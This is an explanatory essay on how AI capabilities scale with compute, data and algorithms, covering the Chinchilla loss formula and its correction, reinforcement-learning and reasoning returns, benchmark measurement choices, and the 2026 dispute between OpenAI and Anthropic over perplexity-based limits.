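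When the researchers plotted loss against each input on logarithmic scales, the points fell close to straight lines, which indicates a power law. Loss was proportional to model size to the power −0.076, to the amount of text to the power −0.095, and to compute to the power −0.050. Doubling a model's size therefore cut the loss by about 5%, and doubling the compute cut it by about 3.4% if the researchers divided it well between size and training. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. The network's shape had little effect on the loss, even when the ratio of width to depth changed fortyfold.

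The models trained only on web pages, but they also improved at predicting books and Wikipedia articles. Loss on those texts was slightly higher than loss on the web pages, and the two fell in step. Judged by success on unseen items, this was a real gain, though only in predicting text.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. With ten times the compute, they should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found a flaw in the experiment behind this advice. During training, developers make gradually smaller adjustments to the model, on a schedule that should match the length of the run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look less effective than they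 could have been.

Using matched schedules and more than 400 new models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, and beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The 2020 curve therefore reflected one way of dividing compute between model size and text, and a different division gave better results.

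### A floor under the loss

Hoffmann's team also fitted a formula to their results:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since no predictor can foresee every next word. The term *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from a model of limited size, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from a limited amount of training text. *A* and *B* set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

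Some of these numbers were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again. The original values fit the data poorly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early and partly because of rounding. The new fit has *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. Its optimal ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which Chinchilla's developers had used, whereas the original formula implied about 70.

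The formula can be used to calculate how much compute a given improvement requires, since training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*. With the corrected exponents, halving the loss due to limited model size requires a model 7.3 times as large, and halving the loss due to limited text requires 6.7 times as many tokens. Doing both requires 7.3 × 6.7, or about 49, times the compute. With the original exponents, the figure is about 90. The table applies the corrected formula to Chinchilla and to hypothetical successors, each trained with 49 times the compute of the one before.

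| Compute, compared with Chinchilla's | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 1.974 | 7.2 |
| 49 times | 0.078 | 1.896 | 6.7 |
| 2,400 times | 0.039 | 1.856 | 6.4 |
| 120,000 times | 0.020 | 1.837 | 6.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.817 | 6.2 |

Measured in loss, AI resembles the farm where each further kilogram of seed yields half as much as the last, except that each step also takes 49 times as much computing power as the one before. Loss has a floor, and Chinchilla was already near it, though it is uncertain whether the gap was 0.16 or, as in the original fit, 0.23. A limit on loss does not necessarily limit ability, because loss averages over every token, most of them easy or unpredictable, while a model's success at a proof may depend on a few hard ones. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that near the floor even a small decrease in loss might greatly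 improve what a model can do.

### The millionfold figure

The most quoted argument against optimism about scaling comes from Toby Ord, the Oxford researcher who applied Jones's equation to AI. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord points out that the straight lines in the 2020 graphs look impressive only because the scales are logarithmic. An exponent of 0.05 is one twentieth, so halving the loss means doubling the compute 20 times, which multiplies it by about a million (2^20). Ord told the careers charity 80,000 Hours in an interview that every halving of the remaining error takes "a million times as much compute". If accuracy is defined as the inverse of loss, compute grows with the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources needed to solve it grow as a fixed power, and intractable if they grow exponentially. The 2020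 law counts as tractable by this test, but Ord notes that the powers computer scientists deal with are rarely higher than 3, and that they would rarely call a problem tractable if the power were 20.

The millionfold figure is correct for the 2020 law, but that law has no floor, so the figure applies to the whole loss, including the part that nobody can remove. For a model like Chinchilla, halving the whole loss would mean going from 1.97 to 0.99, which is far below the floor and impossible with any amount of compute. Halving only the removable part takes 50 to 90 times the compute, far less than a million. A millionfold increase would eliminate more than nine-tenths of the removable part but lower the total loss by only 7%.

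Ord also argues that the Chinchilla results make scaling look worse, because loss plotted against compute bends away from a straight line. But a floor on loss produces this bend even if the loss above the floor follows a perfect power law, so the bend alone does not show that returns to compute are getting worse in any other way.

The main point of Ord's essay still holds after these corrections. GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. By the corrected formula, a 70-fold increase in compute, allocated optimally, slightly more than halves the loss above the floor. People noticed a clear improvement each time, but companies cannot repeat a 70-fold increase many times. Ord calls the laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

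Forethought's essay also contains the best reply. When the laws appeared, the largest training runs were so cheap that a wealthy company could pay for runs thousands of times larger. If the resulting machines could do much of the world's work, training them might be a good investment even when huge increases in compute reduce loss only slightly. Income may also rise much faster than accuracy. Predictability is valuable too, because a developer can compare methods on small runs before paying for a large one. The Chinchilla team chose the size of their model this way.

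However, predictions get worse the further they extend beyond the fitted data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local descriptions of the data, since experiments in different ranges can have different slopes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small runs and used it to predict larger ones. The formula described the full data set well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the small and large runs widened. The lower rows of the table above are therefore illustrations, not forecasts.

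### The supply of text

If model size and training text grow at the same rate, 100 times the compute requires about 10 times the text. By one method, Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with a trillion parameters needs 26.5 trillion tokens of text, and one with ten trillion parameters needs 292 trillion. Chinchilla needed 1.4 trillion. A run with 120,000 times Chinchilla's compute would need about 400 trillion.

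Some good sources of text run out before others. Chinchilla trained on the team's copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times, but used only 13% of their computer code from GitHub. The formula assumes that a model trains on its data no more than once, and the team expected their results to hold only in that case.

If developers could never obtain more than 26.5 trillion tokens of text, then by the corrected formula even an infinitely large model's loss would stay 0.026 above the floor. Reaching that limit would still remove about five-sixths of Chinchilla's avoidable loss. Training would become less efficient before then, because each further reduction would have to come from model size alone.

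Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, suggested that developers who trained models larger than GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 got disappointing results, perhaps because they were running out of high-quality text. Ord agreed but noted that others dispute this. Wiblin added that pessimists about AI progress had probably still been wrong on balance, because developers found other things to scale, mainly reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

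### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. Developers usually do this after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning needs problems with checkable answers but no human-written solutions, so it partly avoids the shortage of text.

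Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time studying its returns. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The researchers described the share of correct answers with an S-shaped curve:

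pass rate = *R*₀ + (*P* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*s*)

*R*₀ is the starting pass rate, *P* is the ceiling and *C* is the compute used. *M* is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and *s* sets how steep the curve is. If *s* is 1, reaching 90% of the possible gain takes nine times *M*, and reaching 99% takes 99 times *M*.

When the team fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor-hours, it closely predicted the second half. Some flattening was inevitable because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, but the fitted ceilings were well below that and differed between recipes. Most of the changes the team tried, such as reordering the problems, made training more or less efficient without moving the ceiling much. However, one small repair raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The software that generated answers and the software that trained the model had calculated slightly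 different probabilities, and the repair was to do the last step of the calculation more precisely. A curve fitted before the repair would therefore have underestimated what the model could learn, even though it was accurate for that recipe.

A better starting model helps too. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that, in the same experiments, a larger model matched and then passed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with a lower pretraining loss consistently scored higher after reinforcement learning, with correlations between loss and score of −0.93 to −0.99. The small reductions in loss from expensive pretraining therefore seem to matter for reasoning.

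It is less clear whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably. One test is to give both the original and the trained model many attempts at each problem. If training only makes good answers more frequent, the original should catch up given enough attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared them with the originals. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was that the trained model did better than the original with one attempt but worse with 1,024. In those cases, training had made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

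One exception was BoxNet, a task that one of the original models seldom solved. Training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Cheng and colleagues also sorted the solutions to 240 questions by strategy. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the original, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether these strategies were new or merely rare. Either way, greater reliability helps a user who wants one correct answer, but it is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can keep extending what a model can do.

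In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord used charts that OpenAI had published about its reasoning models o1 and o3 to estimate that raising a score on a hard mathematics contest from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute. The o1 chart shows the score rising from about 33% to 66% with a hundredfold increase in compute, and a later chart covering both models shows it rising from about 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase.

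Developers could afford such increases because they had started with almost no reinforcement learning. When it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total cost. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that the two costs were equal for its model Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord therefore expected one or two more cheap jumps in reasoning before this route ended. He roughly estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times the compute, which would use five years of the world's electricity.

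The point about the low starting base is sound. The figure of a million is much less certain, since it is the product of several rough estimates taken from different systems and tests. It also assumes that methods stay the same, but in experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a single numerical fix moved the ceiling by nine percentage points. The figure may be roughly right about the effect of more compute alone and still be a poor forecast of progress.

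### Longer reasoning and longer runs

Developers can also use compute when a model is answering a question, by letting it write out a long chain of reasoning first. Ord found that extra compute improves scores more when used this way than when used for reinforcement learning, with a hundredfold increase in reasoning typically enough to raise a score from 20% to 80%. Models learn to use longer chains productively through reinforcement learning, so the two are linked. In one comparison between two of Anthropic's models, most of the improvement came from chains about 30 times as long.

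A developer pays for training once, but reasoning costs money at every use. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord described an early version of o3 that wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old child could do in a couple of minutes. He regards longer reasoning as giving a model more time rather than more intelligence. But some problems stay unsolved however many cheap attempts people make. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a $100,000 query could be worthwhile if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not. In such cases, more spending can sharply raise the value of the answer even if it buys little improvement on a test.

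Two papers from September 2026 examine how these returns depend on the model. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were easy to describe and could be made any length: adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones, and finding the item at a given place in a list. Each model tried 100 examples of each task at each length, from 2 to 500 items.

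The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the problems got longer, but larger models solved longer problems before they failed. On addition, the length that a model could typically handle rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest, a 14-fold gain from a 47-fold increase in size. Doubling the size multiplied the manageable length by about 1.61, an elasticity of 0.69 with a likely range of 0.53 to 0.85. Gains on the other tasks were also less than proportional to size. Larger models wrote about as much text as smaller ones to reach a correct answer.

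These returns diminish, but much more mildly than those for loss. To handle sums twice as long, a model must be 2.7 times as large, while to halve its loss under the 2020 law, it must be about 9,000 times as large. Most of that difference comes from which output is measured. The models tested on sums were distilled, meaning that their developers had trained them on a stronger model's answers, so the result may not hold for models trained in another way.

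In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that work on a task for hours, run programs and revise their solutions. Their data cover ten model versions and 71 tasks, including designing faster software, formal mathematics and scientific problems. Some runs lasted 12 hours. At each moment, a run's score was that of its best solution so far, so the score could never fall.

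Average scores in all ten task categories were still rising at the end. The overall average rose from 38.3 out of 100 at the end of the first interval to 44.9 at the end of the last. But a growing number of runs had stopped improving. The share of models that made any progress on a given task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last.

Models with the same early score could also gain very different amounts from further work. In formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started at similar levels, but their scores then diverged. On one group of software tasks, three models had made at least 91% of their measured gains after using 60% of their budget, while a fourth, GLM 5.2, had made only 71.5%. A curve fitted to one model's runs is therefore a poor predictor of another's.

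Zheng and colleagues used these patterns to write a rule for when to stop a run. Applied to recorded runs, it saved about a third of the time and lowered the final scores by 2.4% on one set of tasks and 3.3% on the other. In many of these runs, the last hours of computing improved the score by almost nothing, and the rule usually identified those runs while they were still in progress.

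## Measurement: how the chosen unit makes returns look smaller or larger

The same set of models can show shrinking, steady or growing gains, depending on the unit used to measure output. For example, four successive models might work through tasks step by step, each making half as many errors as the one before.

| Model | Steps done correctly | Errors per 1,000 steps | Length of task finished half the time |
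|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 100 | 6.6 steps |
| Second | 95% | 50 | 13.5 steps |
| Third | 97.5% | 25 | 27.4 steps |
| Fourth | 98.75% | 12.5 | 55.1 steps |

The same gains can correctly be described as slowing, steady or speeding up, depending on the unit. Accuracy rises by 5, 2.5 and then 1.25 percentage points, so progress seems to be slowing. Each model halves the number of errors, so progress is steady. Task length grows by about 7, 14 and then 28 steps, so progress is speeding up.

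The scale used for the input also matters. In the scaling-law graphs of 2020, straight lines hid steeply rising costs. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people misread charts with a logarithmic cost axis, such as those OpenAI used to introduce o1.

### From steps to whole tasks

The task lengths in the table come from a short formula. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of finishing *t* steps is then *p*^*t*. To find the length *H* that it finishes with probability *s*, we solve *p*^*H* = *s*, which gives

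*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made up of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

| Accuracy per step | Length finished half the time | Length finished nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 21 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 105 steps |
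| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 1,054 steps |

When accuracy per step is close to 100%, the number of steps in a task that a machine finishes half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the task length. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes the task length ten times as long. A user who needs success nine times in ten is limited to much shorter tasks, but their length also grows tenfold.

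But shrinking gains in accuracy don't always produce growing gains in length. If accuracy goes from 98% to 98.5% to 98.75% and keeps closing half the distance to 99%, the lengths are 34, 46 and 55 steps, and they never reach 69. Length grows without limit only if the error rate falls towards zero, and a sceptic can accept the formula and still doubt that it will.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The formula implies that at any fixed accuracy, a model will almost certainly fail a long enough task. More optimistically, it also implies that a task of any fixed length becomes manageable once accuracy is high enough.

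Task length is also an imperfect measure of value. If a person can divide a 693-step job into ten pieces and easily check each one, a model that can complete 69 steps may be almost as useful as one that can complete 693. The ability to complete longer tasks is most valuable when the pieces are hard to check or nobody knows how to divide the job.

### Whether errors are independent

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that one error does not affect the next, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues then tested how models behave in practice, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary pairing five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families,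 had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, which is the easiest because the total starts at zero and there is nothing to add. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, so its accuracy must have averaged below 96% per turn. At a constant 99%, it would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69 turns. Larger models lasted longer, and the benefit of extra size did not seem to shrink, but the researchers tested at most four sizes from each family and declined to fit a scaling law.

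To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers altered the record of earlier turns that the model could see, inserting wrong answers at a chosen rate. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the record contained no errors, and it fell further as they added errors. They call this second effect *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was clean, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

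Errors are therefore not independent in models that answer directly. Self-conditioning matters in tasks that continue after an error, where one error makes the next more likely. It cannot shorten a run that ends at the first error, because the model has no earlier error to react to.

Self-correction has the opposite effect. If a model with 99% accuracy fixes nine in ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the model can manage 693 steps instead of 69. Clustered errors can also make the formula too pessimistic. A model that fails every step of one task in 100 and makes no errors in the others has 99% accuracy per step, but it finishes 99% of tasks, however long they are.

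In another experiment, the models received many words at once, and the researchers measured how many each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even large models managed no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's 18-fold lead over Gemini would correspond to an accuracy per step of 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini, a difference that few benchmarks could detect.

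The experiments are good evidence that a small difference in accuracy can hide a large difference in the length of task a model can complete. They are weaker evidence about ordinary work, where steps vary in difficulty and there are many possible actions. Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for completing long real-world tasks.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

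The same arithmetic can make steady progress look sudden. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They wrote that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of score. Suppose a ten-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If five successive models get 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of digits right, they get about 0.1%, 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35% of answers right. On a test of 100 questions, the first two would each probably score zero. The ability seems to appear suddenly, though accuracy per digit rose by the same amount each time.

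The researchers tested this explanation in three ways. First, they took arithmetic problems on which the GPT-3 family had shown sudden jumps and replaced all-or-nothing marks with the number of token changes needed to correct each answer. Measured this way, the improvement was smooth. With a larger set of questions, they also found that the small models were right more often than chance, which a short test had been too coarse to show.

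Second, they surveyed the results of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two scoring methods, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only when the model ranked the right option first. Third, they produced similar jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported them, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

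These results show that scores can jump without a jump in the model itself, but they don't show that this explains every jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. For example, when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the results can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. The average over many runs then rises gradually, even though each run either succeeds or fails. On some tasks, models also do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a threshold, whichever kind of score researchers use.

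The all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters to the user. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number is no better than one with five. Partial credit better predicts what the next model will be able to do, but it can overstate how useful the current one is.

### Tests with no room left

Progress looks slower than it is when scores approach the highest a test allows. On MMLU, the set of exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, the newsletter Understanding AI lists scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. The first gain was 42.5 points, and the last two were 2.3 and 1.5. But about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating.

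If the true ceiling is 93.5%, GPT-4 missed 7.1 points that it could have earned, GPT-4o missed 4.8 and GPT-4.1 missed 3.3. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each removed about a third of the avoidable errors left by the model before, so progress did not slow on this measure. A few leaked questions or a slightly different ceiling would change the result, so it does not establish that progress was steady, but the small gains in points do not establish that it had slowed either.

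A test that is too hard hides progress in the same way. GPT-2 scored 32.4% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, so the test could hardly have distinguished it from a much weaker model. To tell a false slowdown from a real one, researchers need a test on which the models score neither close to zero nor close to the maximum. Scores on any single test stay in that range for only a few years.

### Joining tests into one scale

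The research group Epoch AI deals with this problem by joining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. For each pairing of a model and a benchmark, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

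Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best reproduce all the known scores. This doesn't require a score for every model on every benchmark. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, but they can still be compared through models from the years between them, which share some benchmarks with each.

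The zero and the unit size of this scale are both conventions. Adding 10 to every *C* and *D* leaves every expected score unchanged, and so does doubling every *C* and *D* while halving every α. On the original scale, the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The published index uses larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, this doesn't make GPT-5 "15% more capable", just as 23 degrees Celsius is not 15% hotter than 20.

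Even the spacing between capability values is partly a matter of choice. If we replace each capability *C* with e^*C* and change the formula to match, the expected scores stay the same, but a straight line on the first scale becomes an exponential curve on the second. Elo ratings are related in this way to the more basic measure of chess strength behind them. We cannot tell from the test scores alone which scale is right.

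A constant gain on the index still has a definite meaning. It multiplies the odds of success on any given benchmark, the ratio of marks won to marks lost, by a constant factor. If that factor is 4 for each new generation and the first model scores 10%, the next four score 31%, 64%, 88% and 97%. Steady progress on the index appears on the benchmark as gains of 21, 33, 24 and 9 points, which first grow and then shrink.

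But equal gains may not be equally useful, and each may cost developers ten times as much as the last. The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes, so if most of them test coding and mathematics, a standstill in other abilities would hardly affect it.

Similar choices affect the *time horizon* reported by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. At a 50% success rate, this resembles the task length in Sinha's formula, but is measured in hours instead of steps. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm of the time horizon because this makes progress roughly linear. A horizon that doubles every year is accelerating when measured in hours, but on the logarithmic scale it grows steadily and accelerates only if its doubling time shortens.

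### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that does not depend on benchmarks. He suggested in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by log-perplexity (the same quantity as loss) after pretraining. They could then agree on limits that nobody would cross until people could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

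Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures for computer code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics once it had a model at about 0.76. These figures correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The differences look small compared with the differences in what the models could do. Pachocki acknowledged that it had not been clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level, so the figures rank the models but do not show how far apart they are in ability.

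He also listed weaknesses in the measure, including that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model can reach. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. He might be right, but this is difficult to check without knowing where the floor is. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed almost half of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but only a quarter if it is 0.30.

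Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies because developers use different *tokenizers*, the programs that cut text into tokens. If one tokenizer's tokens are twice as long as another's, each token is harder to predict, and the average loss per token may double even though the model predicts the text equally well. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's tokenizer and test data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. For other companies, Microsoft suggested measuring loss per byte of text instead.

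The most heated dispute is over how much of a model's ability perplexity measures. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures he used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

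| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, loss hardly changed while the index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both reasoning models, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which was more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise scored 130, 133 and 140 at almost identical losses. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

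Kaplan also argued that a limit on loss would be easy for developers to game and would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. He proposed replacing it with a combination of a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

The figures are strong evidence against using loss as the only measure of ability, but they do not show that pretraining no longer matters. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither was a reasoning model, so lower loss may still bring greater ability when later training is similar. Pachocki had himself noted that loss misses some gains in ability, since written reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. He and Kaplan disagree mainly about whether loss is still a good basis for limits.

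Recent progress in AI looks different depending on which of the two measures is used. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Judged by loss alone, progress had nearly stopped, although the reasoning models of those years could do far more than GPT-4. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

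Toby Ord worried that the bend might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but possible because OpenAI used a small set of test data. LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI likewise attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work. If gw is right, the steep stretch includes some catching up, and extrapolating from it would exaggerate the underlying pace.

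The ECI shows no matching break in its trend. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, describes METR's possible explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas success on many benchmark tasks depends on a long chain of tokens. A model could therefore become much better at predicting the next token without gaining as much from a longer answer. METR offers this only as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

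## Algorithms, data and chips: what each has added

Training experiments hold the recipe fixed, so they leave out much of what developers do between model generations, such as finding better training methods, collecting better text and buying faster chips. Researchers usually call everything that lowers the training compute needed for a given ability *algorithmic progress*, even though part of it comes from better data. They multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get *effective compute*. Using ten times the compute with methods that are three times as efficient raises effective compute 30-fold. Because extra compute alone brings smaller and smaller gains, the pace of progress depends heavily on how fast efficiency rises.

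### Two ways to measure it

The most common method measures algorithmic progress as a residual, the part of a gain that growth in compute does not explain. Suppose that ten times the compute, with the same methods, adds 10 points to a test score. A model from 2020 scores 40, and a model from 2022 with ten times the compute scores 60. Compute accounts for 10 of the 20 extra points. The other 10 equal the gain from another tenfold increase in compute, so efficiency rose tenfold in two years, or by a factor of about 3.2 per year.

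The answer depends heavily on the assumed effect of compute. If ten times the compute adds 15 points, only 5 points are left over, and efficiency grew by a factor of just 1.5 a year. The leftover points also reflect errors in the compute figures and improvements in data.

The other method is *ablation*, in which researchers remove one innovation at a time and retrain the model. Suppose a modern model reaches some target loss with 100 units of compute. Without one innovation it needs 150 units, and without another it needs 200, so they reduce the compute needed by factors of 1.5 and 2. If their effects multiplied, a model without either would need 300 units. If it needs only 240, their savings partly overlap. Ablation tests causes directly, but retraining is expensive, so researchers mostly do it on small models.

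### The main estimates

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the residual method to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They compared the models' losses on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Their formula adapts the one from the Chinchilla study, without its floor:

loss = *A*/(*N* × e^(*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)))^α + *B*/(*D* × e^(*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀)))^β

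As before, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *Y* is the year of publication, *Y*₀ is a reference year, and *a* and *b* are the yearly rates at which models make better use of parameters and text. The team found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% range 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell roughly threefold each year. Projected over 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, while the compute developers used grew about a millionfold.

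The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any one year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this assumption can distort the result. If the developers with the best methods also use the most text, the formula attributes some of the methods' effect to the text and underestimates progress. It overestimates progress if developers with good methods use less text because they are already ahead. In a simulation with true progress of 45% a year, the formula gave estimates from 16.5% to 93%, depending on how the quality of developers' methods was related to the amount of text they used.

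The estimate may be too high, because experiments with fixed methods put the exponent β at about 0.37, while Ho's team got about 0.04. Taken at face value, this gap would make the true growth rate a ninth of the estimate, or about 13% a year instead of a tripling. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two sets of models differ in many other ways.

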